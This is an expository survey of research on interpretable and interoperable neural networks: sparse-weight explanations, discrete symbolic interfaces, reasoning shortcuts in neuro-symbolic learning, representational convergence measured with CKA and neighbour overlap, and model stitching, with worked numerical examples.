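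To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose switching the weight off raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring it where the rule applies recovers 0.0009 of this, or 90%, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules that apply almost everywhere.

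| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLPs. The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives ranges of 17–35% and 5–9%, which match the less strict column. Sparse models have a larger advantage in the stricter column. The advantage also held when four different language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

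The method can show detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect numbers. Its nine incoming weights had separate rules, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the zeros, which make up 98–99% of the weights. In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The true share of explainable weights could be higher, because most rules depended only on a token and its immediate neighbours. A weight that matters only inside an open string, for example, could easily count as unexplained.

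## Can parts of a network exchange symbols instead of vectors?

Sparse weights leave an analyst with fewer connections to follow, but each one still carries an unlabelled number. A designer can instead allow the parts of a network to send each other only symbols, items from a finite list. A symbol helps an analyst only if they know what it stands for, so it matters how symbols get their meaning.

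| Interface | Example of a message | What sets the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned codes | Code 17 | Training, which adjusts sender and receiver together |
| Human vocabulary | "cat" 80%, "cap" 20% | A designer's list of units and labelled examples |
| Inputs to a logic program | colour = red | A programmer's rules, plus whatever the network learns to attach to each name |

### Messages made of learned codes

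Liu, Lamb and colleagues put a VQ-VAE codebook between the parts of a network in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization* (2021). They cut each message into segments, as in product quantisation, but all segments and all parts share one codebook. With the four codes from the VQ-VAE example, the message (0.9, −0.8, −0.7, 1.1) becomes code 2 followed by code 3, or (1, −1, −1, 1). Two segments with four possible codes each allow 16 different messages.

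The researchers tried this in three designs. In transformers, they quantised the output of attention in the last two layers, just before it joined the residual stream. In graph neural networks, which represent objects as nodes and relations as edges, they quantised the sum of the messages reaching each node. The third was a recurrent network whose modules communicate through attention. In all three, each part kept its own continuous state.

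They argue that a network with fewer possible messages should generalise better, since the receiving part has fewer messages to learn to interpret. They support this with a theorem. Take a fixed codebook of L codes, messages of G segments and n training examples. With probability 1 − δ, the amount that any one message contributes to an average score differs between the training examples and new ones by at most

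α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

where α is the largest size the score can have. G ln L is the logarithm of the number of possible messages, L^G. With 15 segments, 30 codes, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the limit is about 0.05α. For continuous messages of 100,000 numbers, the corresponding theorem replaces G ln L, which is 51, with about 1.2 million. The limit is then more than 7α, which rules out nothing.

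The theorem provides weaker support than it seems to because it covers each message separately, so small differences could add up over many messages. It also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, but most of the experiments deliberately changed the test conditions.

One test that didn't change them used pictures of coloured shapes with questions about one, two or three objects. These are the transformer's accuracies:

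| Question about | Continuous messages | 1 segment | 8 segments | 16 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Two objects | 76.0% | 80.5% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Three objects | 57.3% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 61.3% |

Codes helped most with questions about several objects, which require information to move between positions. In another test, graph networks predicted movement in eight Atari games from unfamiliar starting points. Codes raised the average score in all eight games, for example from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong. The paper reports six of the improvements as statistically significant, but only five of its p-values are below 0.05, and the p-value for Boxing is 0.69.

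Quantising other parts of the networks worked less well than quantising the messages, which suggests that it matters which part is quantised. But Liu and colleagues measured only performance. They hoped a common codebook would make parts easier to exchange, but did not exchange any or check what the codes meant. The networks were also small by current standards. In 2022, members of the group published a follow-up in which the network sets how coarse each message should be, and reported further gains on visual reasoning and reinforcement learning. No independent group has yet tested the method at large scale.

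### A vocabulary that people chose

A speech recogniser usually has an encoder, which turns a recording into a series of hidden states, and a decoder, which turns those states into text. Dalmia, Mohamed and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Encoder-Decoder Modularity in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained two such systems on the same 300 hours of speech. The systems had the same design but different random starting weights. Each made errors on about 8.5% of words. When the researchers exchanged the encoders, the error rates rose to 569% and 597%. (A rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. If the recording contains one word and the system writes six wrong ones, the rate is 600%.)

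The encoder outputs a probability for each unit in a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, and the decoder receives only these probabilities, so that the parts can be exchanged. An extra loss, called CTC, compares the probabilities with the transcript. The transcript doesn't show when each unit occurs in the recording, so CTC adds up the probabilities of every possible timing. Suppose a recording has two time steps and its transcript is "a". At each step, the encoder gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and silence 0.4. The transcript fits "a" at both steps (0.36), only at the first (0.24) or only at the second (0.24). The total is 0.84, and the loss is −ln 0.84 = 0.17.

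The researchers tried several ways of passing these outputs to the decoder. One averages the units' learned vectors, weighted by each unit's probability. Another passes only the ranking of the most likely units.

| What the decoder receives | Word errors, original pairs | Word errors, exchanged encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 8.5%, 8.5% | 569%, 597% |
| Logarithms of the probabilities | 8.0%, 8.0% | 61.4%, 55.2% |
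| Probabilities | 8.7%, 8.8% | 9.0%, 8.6% |
| Ranking of the 20 likeliest units | 8.4%, 8.6% | 8.6%, 8.5% |

Taking logarithms can let a readable interface carry hidden information, because it magnifies the differences between very small probabilities. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 are almost equal as inputs, but their logarithms are −9.2 and −13.8. Dalmia and colleagues conclude that the decoder had learned to use its own encoder's particular pattern of errors among very unlikely units. This made the original encoder-decoder pairs more accurate and the exchanged pairs far less accurate. Exchanging the parts exposed this problem, which is the same as concept leakage.

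Adding the CTC loss did not make encoders interchangeable if the decoder could still use the hidden states. In that case, exchanging encoders gave error rates of 747% and 851%. For the exchange to work, the shared vocabulary has to be the only connection between the encoder and the decoder.

### LegoNN: reusing a decoder for another task

In *LegoNN*, Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) extended the method to parts trained for different tasks. They added a component that adjusts the length of the encoder's output, because a spoken sentence produces many more time steps than a written one. They then joined the decoder from a German-to-English translation system to encoders trained separately on other data, with no further training. The parts shared only a vocabulary, which the researchers had built in advance from text for both tasks.

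| Task | Ordinary system | New encoder alone | New encoder with the German–English decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English (BLEU, higher is better) | 34.0 | 30.7 | 35.0 |
| English speech (word errors, lower is better) | 18.4% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The borrowed decoder had trained on 7.4 million sentence pairs and the Romanian system on only 610,000, so the extra point probably comes from the larger data set, and the interface made it possible to reuse that training. But the decoder that received only rankings did poorly on speech, with 22.8% errors. Rankings had been the safest choice for exchanges within one task, but Dalmia and colleagues suggest that rankings change too much between tasks.

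They also built a speech recogniser from three separately trained parts: a phoneme recogniser trained on European Parliament speeches, a pronunciation model trained on TED talks, and the translation decoder. Its error rate was 19.0% as assembled and 14.8% after the whole system was trained further.

Another experiment separates the effect of the format from the effect of the meaning. The researchers trained translation systems with the same kind of probability interface but without the CTC loss, so nothing tied a vocabulary entry to the word fragment it was named after. These systems scored 29.2 BLEU, the same as those with the loss. When the researchers swapped encoders between systems, those with the loss scored 28.7 and those without it scored 0.0, evidently because each system had learned its own use for the entries.

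How much performance a network loses by using a fixed vocabulary depends on the task. On English-to-German translation, LegoNN scored 27.5 against 28.3 for an ordinary system, while on speech the two were about equal. A fixed vocabulary also passes on only what its designer thought to include. Written word fragments, for example, carry what a speaker said but mostly lose the tone of voice.

### When a program does the reasoning

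Neural-symbolic systems replace the receiving network with a program. A network assigns probabilities to symbols, and the program applies rules that a person wrote. In DeepProbLog, a well-known example, the probability of an answer is the total probability of the symbol combinations that lead to it.

Suppose the input is two images of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the program computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The network gives the first image a 90% probability of being a 1 and the second a 20% probability. The program then calculates the probability that the answer is 1 as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This formula has a useful gradient, so the network can learn from the correct exclusive-or answers without anyone labelling the digits.

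But correct answers don't guarantee correct symbols. Suppose the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits in the images | Correct answer | Symbols from the network | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network assigns the wrong symbol to every digit, yet all its final answers are correct. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the table already contains every possible pair of digits. The error appears when someone reuses the network with a different rule. For example, a program that checks whether both digits are 1 would give the wrong answer for 0, 0 and for 1, 1.

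*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) counts the possible shortcuts in a task with images of three digits, each 0 or 1, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are eight combinations of digits, four for each answer. A network that reads all three images at once can read any combination as any of the four that give the same answer. There are therefore 4⁸ = 65,536 ways of reading the images that always give the right answer, but only one of them identifies every digit correctly. In the paper's experiment, the network learned wrong symbols while fitting the answers perfectly.

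Shortcuts can be dangerous. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that stops a car if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car every time, though its explanation is false. If an engineer reuses this network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians.

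*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. It also finds that testing every swap of two symbols is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the program subtracts one symbol from another modulo 3. Swapping any two symbols changes some answers, but shifting all three (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0) changes none.

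### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but ruling out every shortcut in the three-digit task takes labels for all eight combinations. Requiring the network to rebuild the images from its symbols reduces the 65,536 readings to 4! × 4! = 576, because the network can no longer give two combinations the same symbols. Labels for six of the eight combinations are then enough to rule out the remaining shortcuts. With rebuilding alone, the network in the experiment still learned wrong symbols.

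A network that reads each image separately, with the same weights every time, has far fewer ways to misread the digits and still get the right answer. If it always gives the same digit the same symbol, it has none in the three-digit task, because inverting all three digits changes the answer. With two digits, inverting both leaves the answer unchanged, so the network can still learn the inverted reading.

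| Remedy | Does it rule out the inverted reading of two digits? |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the images from the symbols | No, inverted symbols contain the same information |
| Read each image separately | No |
| Also train on the sum of the digits | Yes, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ |
| Label one example of each digit | Yes, if other images of the digit have similar hidden states |

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) develops the last remedy. Its network turns each image into a vector and compares it with the vectors of a few labelled examples, called prototypes. For example, an image at a squared distance of 1 from the labelled 0 and 3 from the labelled 1 gets a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 88% of being a 0. Training on the program's answers also moves images relative to the prototypes, so the labels influence the unlabelled images. With one labelled example per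 concept, the F1 score for the concepts, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with logical patterns.

These tasks suit prototypes because images of the same digit look alike, while pedestrians in street scenes vary much more. In the survey by Marconato and colleagues, four remedies, including prototypes, have results on a driving task, and none removes all the shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) also found no remedy that works widely, and reports that shortcuts occur even with large, unbiased datasets.

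A shortcut that can't be removed may still be detectable. A method called bears trains several networks and rewards them for finding different readings that all give correct answers. Where the networks disagree, the answers alone aren't enough to determine what the symbol means. In the exclusive-or task, half the networks might invert the digits, so their average probability for each symbol would be 50%.

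A single network often cannot represent this doubt. If the images are 1 and 0, it should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 50% each. But many systems treat the two symbols as independent, so if each symbol has a 50% chance of being 1, all four pairs get a probability of 25%, including (1, 1) and (0, 0). The correct answer then has a probability of only 50%, so training pushes the network to choose one reading with confidence, even if it is wrong.

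### Codes that agents invent together

In research on emergent communication, two networks, usually called agents, learn a code from rewards for cooperating. Researchers don't assign meanings to the symbols. One agent might receive an object as input and send a symbol, which the other must use to pick that object from a set.

With ten objects and ten symbols, there are 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes, and all of them earn the same reward. Two agents that train together settle on one code, which is fully discrete and works perfectly between them. If we pair a sender from one training run with a receiver from another, and their codes are unrelated, they will agree on one object in ten on average, which is no better than guessing.

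Other-Play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains agents to avoid such arbitrary choices. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together usually settle on one of the nine, but a new partner will have settled on the same one only a ninth of the time, so the pair earns 0.11 on average. Other-Play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for one partner during training. Choosing any of them then earns 0.11 on average, so both agents learn to choose the tenth and earn 0.9, even with a partner they didn't train with. The method also improved cooperation between separately trained agents in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints.

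Other-Play requires the equivalent choices to be specified in advance. It also can't give symbols meanings without something to base them on. If all ten symbols and all ten objects are interchangeable, relabelling makes every message useless in a single exchange. The agents need some difference that both can recognise, such as one symbol that takes more effort to send and one object that is rarer.

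Another option is to let the codes differ and translate between them. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas and colleagues matched messages by what they would lead a listener to believe about the speaker's situation. If symbol 7 in one code and symbol 3 in another both indicate a red cube, each is a translation of the other. In 2024, Dylan Cope and Peter McBurney proposed a method for an agent joining a group that already has a code. The agent first invents its own code by training with a copy of itself, then learns from recorded conversations how to translate between its code and the group's.

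Translating between two codes requires examples of both in comparable situations, and it works only to the extent that the codes capture the same distinctions. If one code represents only an object's colour and the other only its shape, the symbol for "red" has no equivalent in the second code.

### Reading symbols that nobody defined

Learned symbols are easier to interpret if each symbol stands for one thing and each thing has one symbol. Lorello and Lippi, in *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* (2023), call these properties non-ambiguity and purity, respectively. They trained networks to turn images of handwritten digits into strings of 4 to 24 bits, which other networks then used to identify the digit and add pairs of digits.

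Longer strings made the codes less ambiguous but also less pure, because the networks spread each digit over more codes. This spread was hard to detect from accuracy alone. In one setting, the score for identifying digits rose only from 0.95 with 4 bits to 0.99 with 24, while the number of possible codes for the ten digits rose from 16 to almost 17 million.

Symbols can also lose much of the information that made the original state useful. In *Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning*, Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz (2025) trained a network to describe photographs in up to eight symbols. The network learned without labels, by matching the output of an existing vision model. They then sorted the photographs into ten categories by comparing each with its nearest neighbours, which was 91% accurate with the vision model's continuous states and at most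 50% accurate with the symbols. They interpret a symbol by looking at the part of the photograph the network attended to when producing it. This location alone isn't enough to identify the symbol's meaning, because a symbol linked to a dog's head could mean "dog", "brown" or "round".

People can sometimes name the symbols after training. If a network has ten symbols and uses each for exactly one digit, labelled images of nine digits are enough to name all ten, regardless of which symbol the network assigned to which digit. Even the inverted reading in the exclusive-or task would then be harmless, because someone could swap the two names. But if the network uses one symbol for both 3 and 5, renaming cannot separate them. And if it spreads each digit over thousands of codes, someone has to find a labelled example for every code.

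## Do separately trained networks form the same internal representation?

Agents trained together to communicate can develop any of millions of equally good codes, so agents from different training runs can rarely decode each other's messages. Networks that compute with continuous vectors can store the same information in even more ways.

### The same information in different coordinates

Suppose network A stores the toy network's colour and shape as (c, s), and network B stores them in the rotated form. A's last layer computes the colour with the weights (1, 0) and B's with (0.71, 0.71), and both networks classify every colour correctly. But if B's last layer receives A's state for a red ball, (1, −1), its output is 0.71 − 0.71 = 0, which doesn't identify a colour.

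If a network computes its output as Wh from a hidden state h and weights W, then for any invertible matrix V, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. V can rotate, stretch or skew the state.

More training data doesn't necessarily make separately trained networks form the same representation. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small linear autoencoders from different starting weights and on different samples of the same data. With plain gradient descent, no pair counted as similar on any of three measures, even with unlimited data. But with weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once there were about 4,000 training examples.

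### Two measures of similarity

Because the coordinates of a network's internal states are arbitrary, researchers compare the relations between states. They run both networks on the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce nearby states in one network also produce nearby states in the other.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It subtracts each network's average state, puts the remaining states in the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and computes

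CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two n × n tables, which list the inner products between all pairs of inputs in each network. Rotating a state or rescaling it evenly leaves CKA unchanged, so networks A and B score 1. Stretching one direction more than another lowers the score.

Neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs.

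The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each network represents a word by one number.

| Words | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, kitten | −3.1, −2.9 | −1.1, −0.9 |
| car, van | −1.1, −0.9 | 2.9, 3.1 |
| oak, pine | 0.9, 1.1 | −3.1, −2.9 |
| flute, violin | 2.9, 3.1 | 0.9, 1.1 |

In both networks, each word's nearest neighbour is its partner, so the overlap with k = 1 is perfect. But the networks arrange the four pairs differently. With one number per word, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers, and here it is almost exactly 0.

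CKA can also be high when the networks share no nearest neighbours. Suppose network A puts cat, dog and horse at 0, 1 and 3, and network B puts them at 0, 3 and 1. Both networks put car, bus and train 100 units above cat, dog and horse respectively. The large gap between animals and vehicles raises CKA to 0.999, but no word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 0.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

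In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, objectives and kinds of input are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. They argue in part that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best representation.

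"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. The models that did well on more tasks shared more nearest neighbours with each other. The paper then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and measured how much each image's nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's, using the 10 nearest in the main test. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with the vision models.

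The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated networks and 1 for a perfect match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also accept that images and text carry partly different information, since no photograph fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### The Aristotelian reanalysis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways in which larger networks can look more alike by chance. The first is through width. Two unrelated networks have a CKA above zero, and this chance level rises with the number of dimensions over which their states spread. If the states for 1,024 inputs spread over an effective 300 dimensions in both networks, the chance level is 300/1,023, or about 0.29. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width.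 It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of nearest neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs.

The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, the researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this is negative. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

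Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours.

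In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that a network's internal state is a sum of directions for an object's attributes, plus noise. Under this model, a cat and a dog are close together in any good network because they share many attributes, but larger distances differ because each network gives the attributes different weights. In support of this, they found that features extracted with sparse autoencoders were often more similar across models than the original hidden states. Common words also matched better than rare ones, as one would expect if networks learn rare words less precisely.

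### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Even when a vision model and a language model agree on nearest neighbours, they may agree only on broad categories. A set of only 1,024 images may contain few cars, so an image of a car can have the same nearest neighbour in both models. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

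Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories.

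More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Recent language models also departed from the original trend, because their overlap with vision models levelled off as their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose.

Agreement was much closer between models that take the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues ranked the distances between images of the same category, using captions for the language models. The rankings from six language models of different families correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Language models learn from overlapping web text, which may account for part of this agreement.

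### An attempt to reconcile the two views

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues proposed that these studies conflict mainly because they use tests that differ in strictness. The strictest test is agreement on all distances, which implies agreement on neighbours, but not the other way round. Measuring overlap among the ten nearest neighbours also becomes a stricter test as images are added, because those ten are then much closer. The researchers call their proposal the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, after the mathematical term for this kind of ordering.

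They also found that under the Aristotelian calibration, the layer with the highest chance level can set the threshold for the whole network, even if the best match is in a different layer. This table shows how consistently CKA with vision models rises with the size of the language model, on a scale from −1 (always falls) to 1 (always rises).

| Language models | Best pair of layers, raw | Best pair of layers, calibrated |
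|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for global convergence is limited, since LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. The trends also depend on small choices. For BLOOMZ, not clipping extreme values reversed the middle-layer trend for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

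The reconciliation explains why the studies reached different conclusions, but the models still differ. Two networks could in principle rank all distances between inputs identically and still have a low CKA, if one compressed the long distances. When the researchers tested this on real vision and language models, allowing for such a distortion explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit. The remaining mismatch was disagreement about which inputs are closer together.

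### Untrained networks can be more alike than trained ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They measured CKA and neighbour overlap (k = 5) at the last token of each problem. The models come from eight families, but some are different sizes of the same model, so not every pair is fully independent.

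For comparison, they also measured networks with random weights and no training.

| Networks | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Two untrained transformers can have a high CKA, so a high CKA does not by itself show that two networks have learned the same thing. Random layers tend to preserve some of the similarities in their input, so two problems with similar wording can have similar states in any untrained transformer.

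Usama and Chang go further and conclude that representations start out similar and diverge through learning. The scores are weaker evidence for that. Trained networks' representations might be less similar overall but more similar in useful ways, such as in which problems they group as needing the same method, and a single average can't show this. The average also depends heavily on which layers it includes. Elsewhere in the paper, trained models score 0.875 in their earlier layers and 0.274 in their later ones, so a mixture of layers might explain the 0.612.

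The CKA scores are also raw, and untrained networks could have a different chance level. But chance can't explain the whole result, because untrained networks also scored higher on neighbour overlap, where the score expected by chance is only 5/799, or 0.006.

### Model stitching

Model stitching is a more practical test. It connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained adapter, usually a matrix and a constant vector. For the toy networks, an adapter that rotates A's state by 45° lets B's last layer classify every colour correctly.

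Huh and colleagues recount the early results. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched together vision networks trained on two different image collections, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. In 2021, Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels closely matched networks trained with them. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined system could caption images.

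These adapters learned from matched examples. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) tries to find an adapter from the shape of the data alone. It scales every state to length 1 and rotates one network's states until their dense regions lie over the other's. The tests used pairs of networks with the same design and training images.

| Images | Accuracy, rotation from 1,024 matched examples | Accuracy, rotation without matches |
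|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.79% | 96.55% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 73.48% | 72.80% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 34.51% | 31.20% |

A rotation can't add information or recognise an object by itself, so these results are good evidence that the paired networks have similar geometry. But the search needs many restarts and takes about an hour. Aligning more complex states, such as word embeddings in two languages, often still requires matched examples.

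### How an adapter can overstate similarity

*KLAS* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train an adapter. Task-loss matching trains it to make the stitched network's answers correct, while direct matching trains it to reproduce the receiving network's own states.

Task-loss matching can hide large differences. Suppose the sending network records only the colour, c, while B records colour and shape. An adapter that outputs (0.71c, 0.71c) makes B's last layer name every colour correctly, but B never produces the state (0.71, 0.71) for any of the four objects. Direct matching would produce the same adapter but would also show that it misses half of the variation in B's states. However, direct matching can be too strict, because the missing half is irrelevant to naming colours. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes the two methods as opposite extremes.

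An adapter with several layers may do the task itself. If it received raw pixels, it could learn to recognise the colour and pass on the answer, and the stitched network would work without any contribution from the sender. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights. If that works almost as well, the adapter is doing most of the task.

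It also matters whether stitching works in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network's own layer is a perfect adapter from that layer's input to its output. The output may have lost information that the input contained, and only stitching from the output back to the input would reveal the loss.

### Relative representations

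In 2022, Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations, which avoid the adapter by giving both networks a common set of coordinates. The method chooses a set of inputs, called anchors, and describes every other input by the cosine similarity between its state and each anchor's state.

Suppose the anchors are the red cube and the red ball. In network A, the blue cube's state is (−1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the red cube and −1 with the red ball. In network B, its state is (−1.41, 0), but the similarities are still 0 and −1. A decoder trained on these similarities can therefore use them from either network. Moschella and colleagues used this to connect an encoder trained on one language to a decoder trained on another.

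Cosine similarity stays the same when a network's states are rotated, but it can change when they are stretched unevenly. If A made its shape number three times as large, the similarity between the red cube and the red ball would change from 0 to −0.8. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, replace cosine similarity with a distance based on the decoder's output. They move in small steps from an input's state to an anchor's state and add up how much the output changes. If a network stretches its states and its decoder undoes the stretching, this distance stays the same.

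They report better stitching and retrieval than earlier methods, across autoencoders and large vision models. The drawback is that the method runs the decoder for every step towards every anchor.

### Similar geometry, different reasoning

Two networks can hold identical states and use them differently. If both store (c, s), but one outputs the colour and the other the shape, their CKA is still 1. Neither CKA nor neighbour overlap accounts for the weights after the hidden state.

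The choice of test inputs can also hide a difference in what the states represent. Suppose one network records only colour, another records only shape, and a researcher compares them on red cubes and blue balls. Their states would be identical for every test input and would differ only on a red ball or a blue cube. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that correlation-based measures cannot determine which of several possible things a state represents. It recommends studying how networks use their states in tasks.

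Usama and Chang's results on language models give some evidence that this gap matters in practice. Pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those most models solved (0.830). It dropped to 0.274 in later layers, which fits the idea that models encode a problem similarly and then process it differently. But later layers also prepare each model's next token, so they might differ even if the reasoning were the same.

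The researchers also trained a probe to predict from one model's states whether that model's answer was correct, then applied the probe to other models. Its predictions were right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. The models therefore made little use of those directions, but a probe this close to guessing may have missed the relevant information.

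Mathematics was an exception to the pattern, with a CKA of 0.89 on the problems most models solved and 0.76 on those most models failed. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models have to work in similar ways because few methods of calculation give the right answer, but they have not tested this explanation.

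## Can one network continue from another's internal state?

In model stitching, the network that supplies the last layers may have little left to compute. If the first layers have already identified a cat in an image, the last layers only have to output that answer. A stricter test withholds some information from the first network, so the second must do part of the computation itself.

### A sum that the sender cannot finish

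Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, built such a test from arithmetic modulo 4, which keeps only the remainder after division by 4. The sending network receives a starting number s and a step r₁, computes m = (s + r₁) mod 4, and passes on a short vector, the message. The receiving network gets this message and a second step r₂, which the sender never receives, and must output y = (m + r₂) mod 4.

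Suppose s = 3 and r₁ = 2, so m = 1. If r₂ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the correct answer is 1, 2, 3 or 0, respectively. All four values of r₂ are equally common, so a sender that put a final answer in its message would be right at most 25% of the time. To do better, the receiver has to combine r₂ with what the message encodes.

Bagheri measures success by the probability that the receiver gives to the correct answer, p:

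recovery = (p with the sender's message − p with a corrupted state) / (p with the receiver's own state − p with a corrupted state)

If the three probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.95, in the order they first appear, recovery is (0.80 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.83. Across 2,450 ordered pairs of separately trained networks, average recovery was 0.838, compared with 0.049 when the sender's message came from an altered input. The receivers were therefore using the content of the messages and continuing the calculation.

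### Publishing the interface before training

These networks shared no weights and had no access to one another's hidden states, and Bagheri fitted no adapter between them. They did share a task and a specification of the interface, written before training. Such a specification sets out four things:

- the format of a message, such as four numbers
- the point in the computation at which a network sends it
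- what the message must mean
- what a receiver must be able to compute from it

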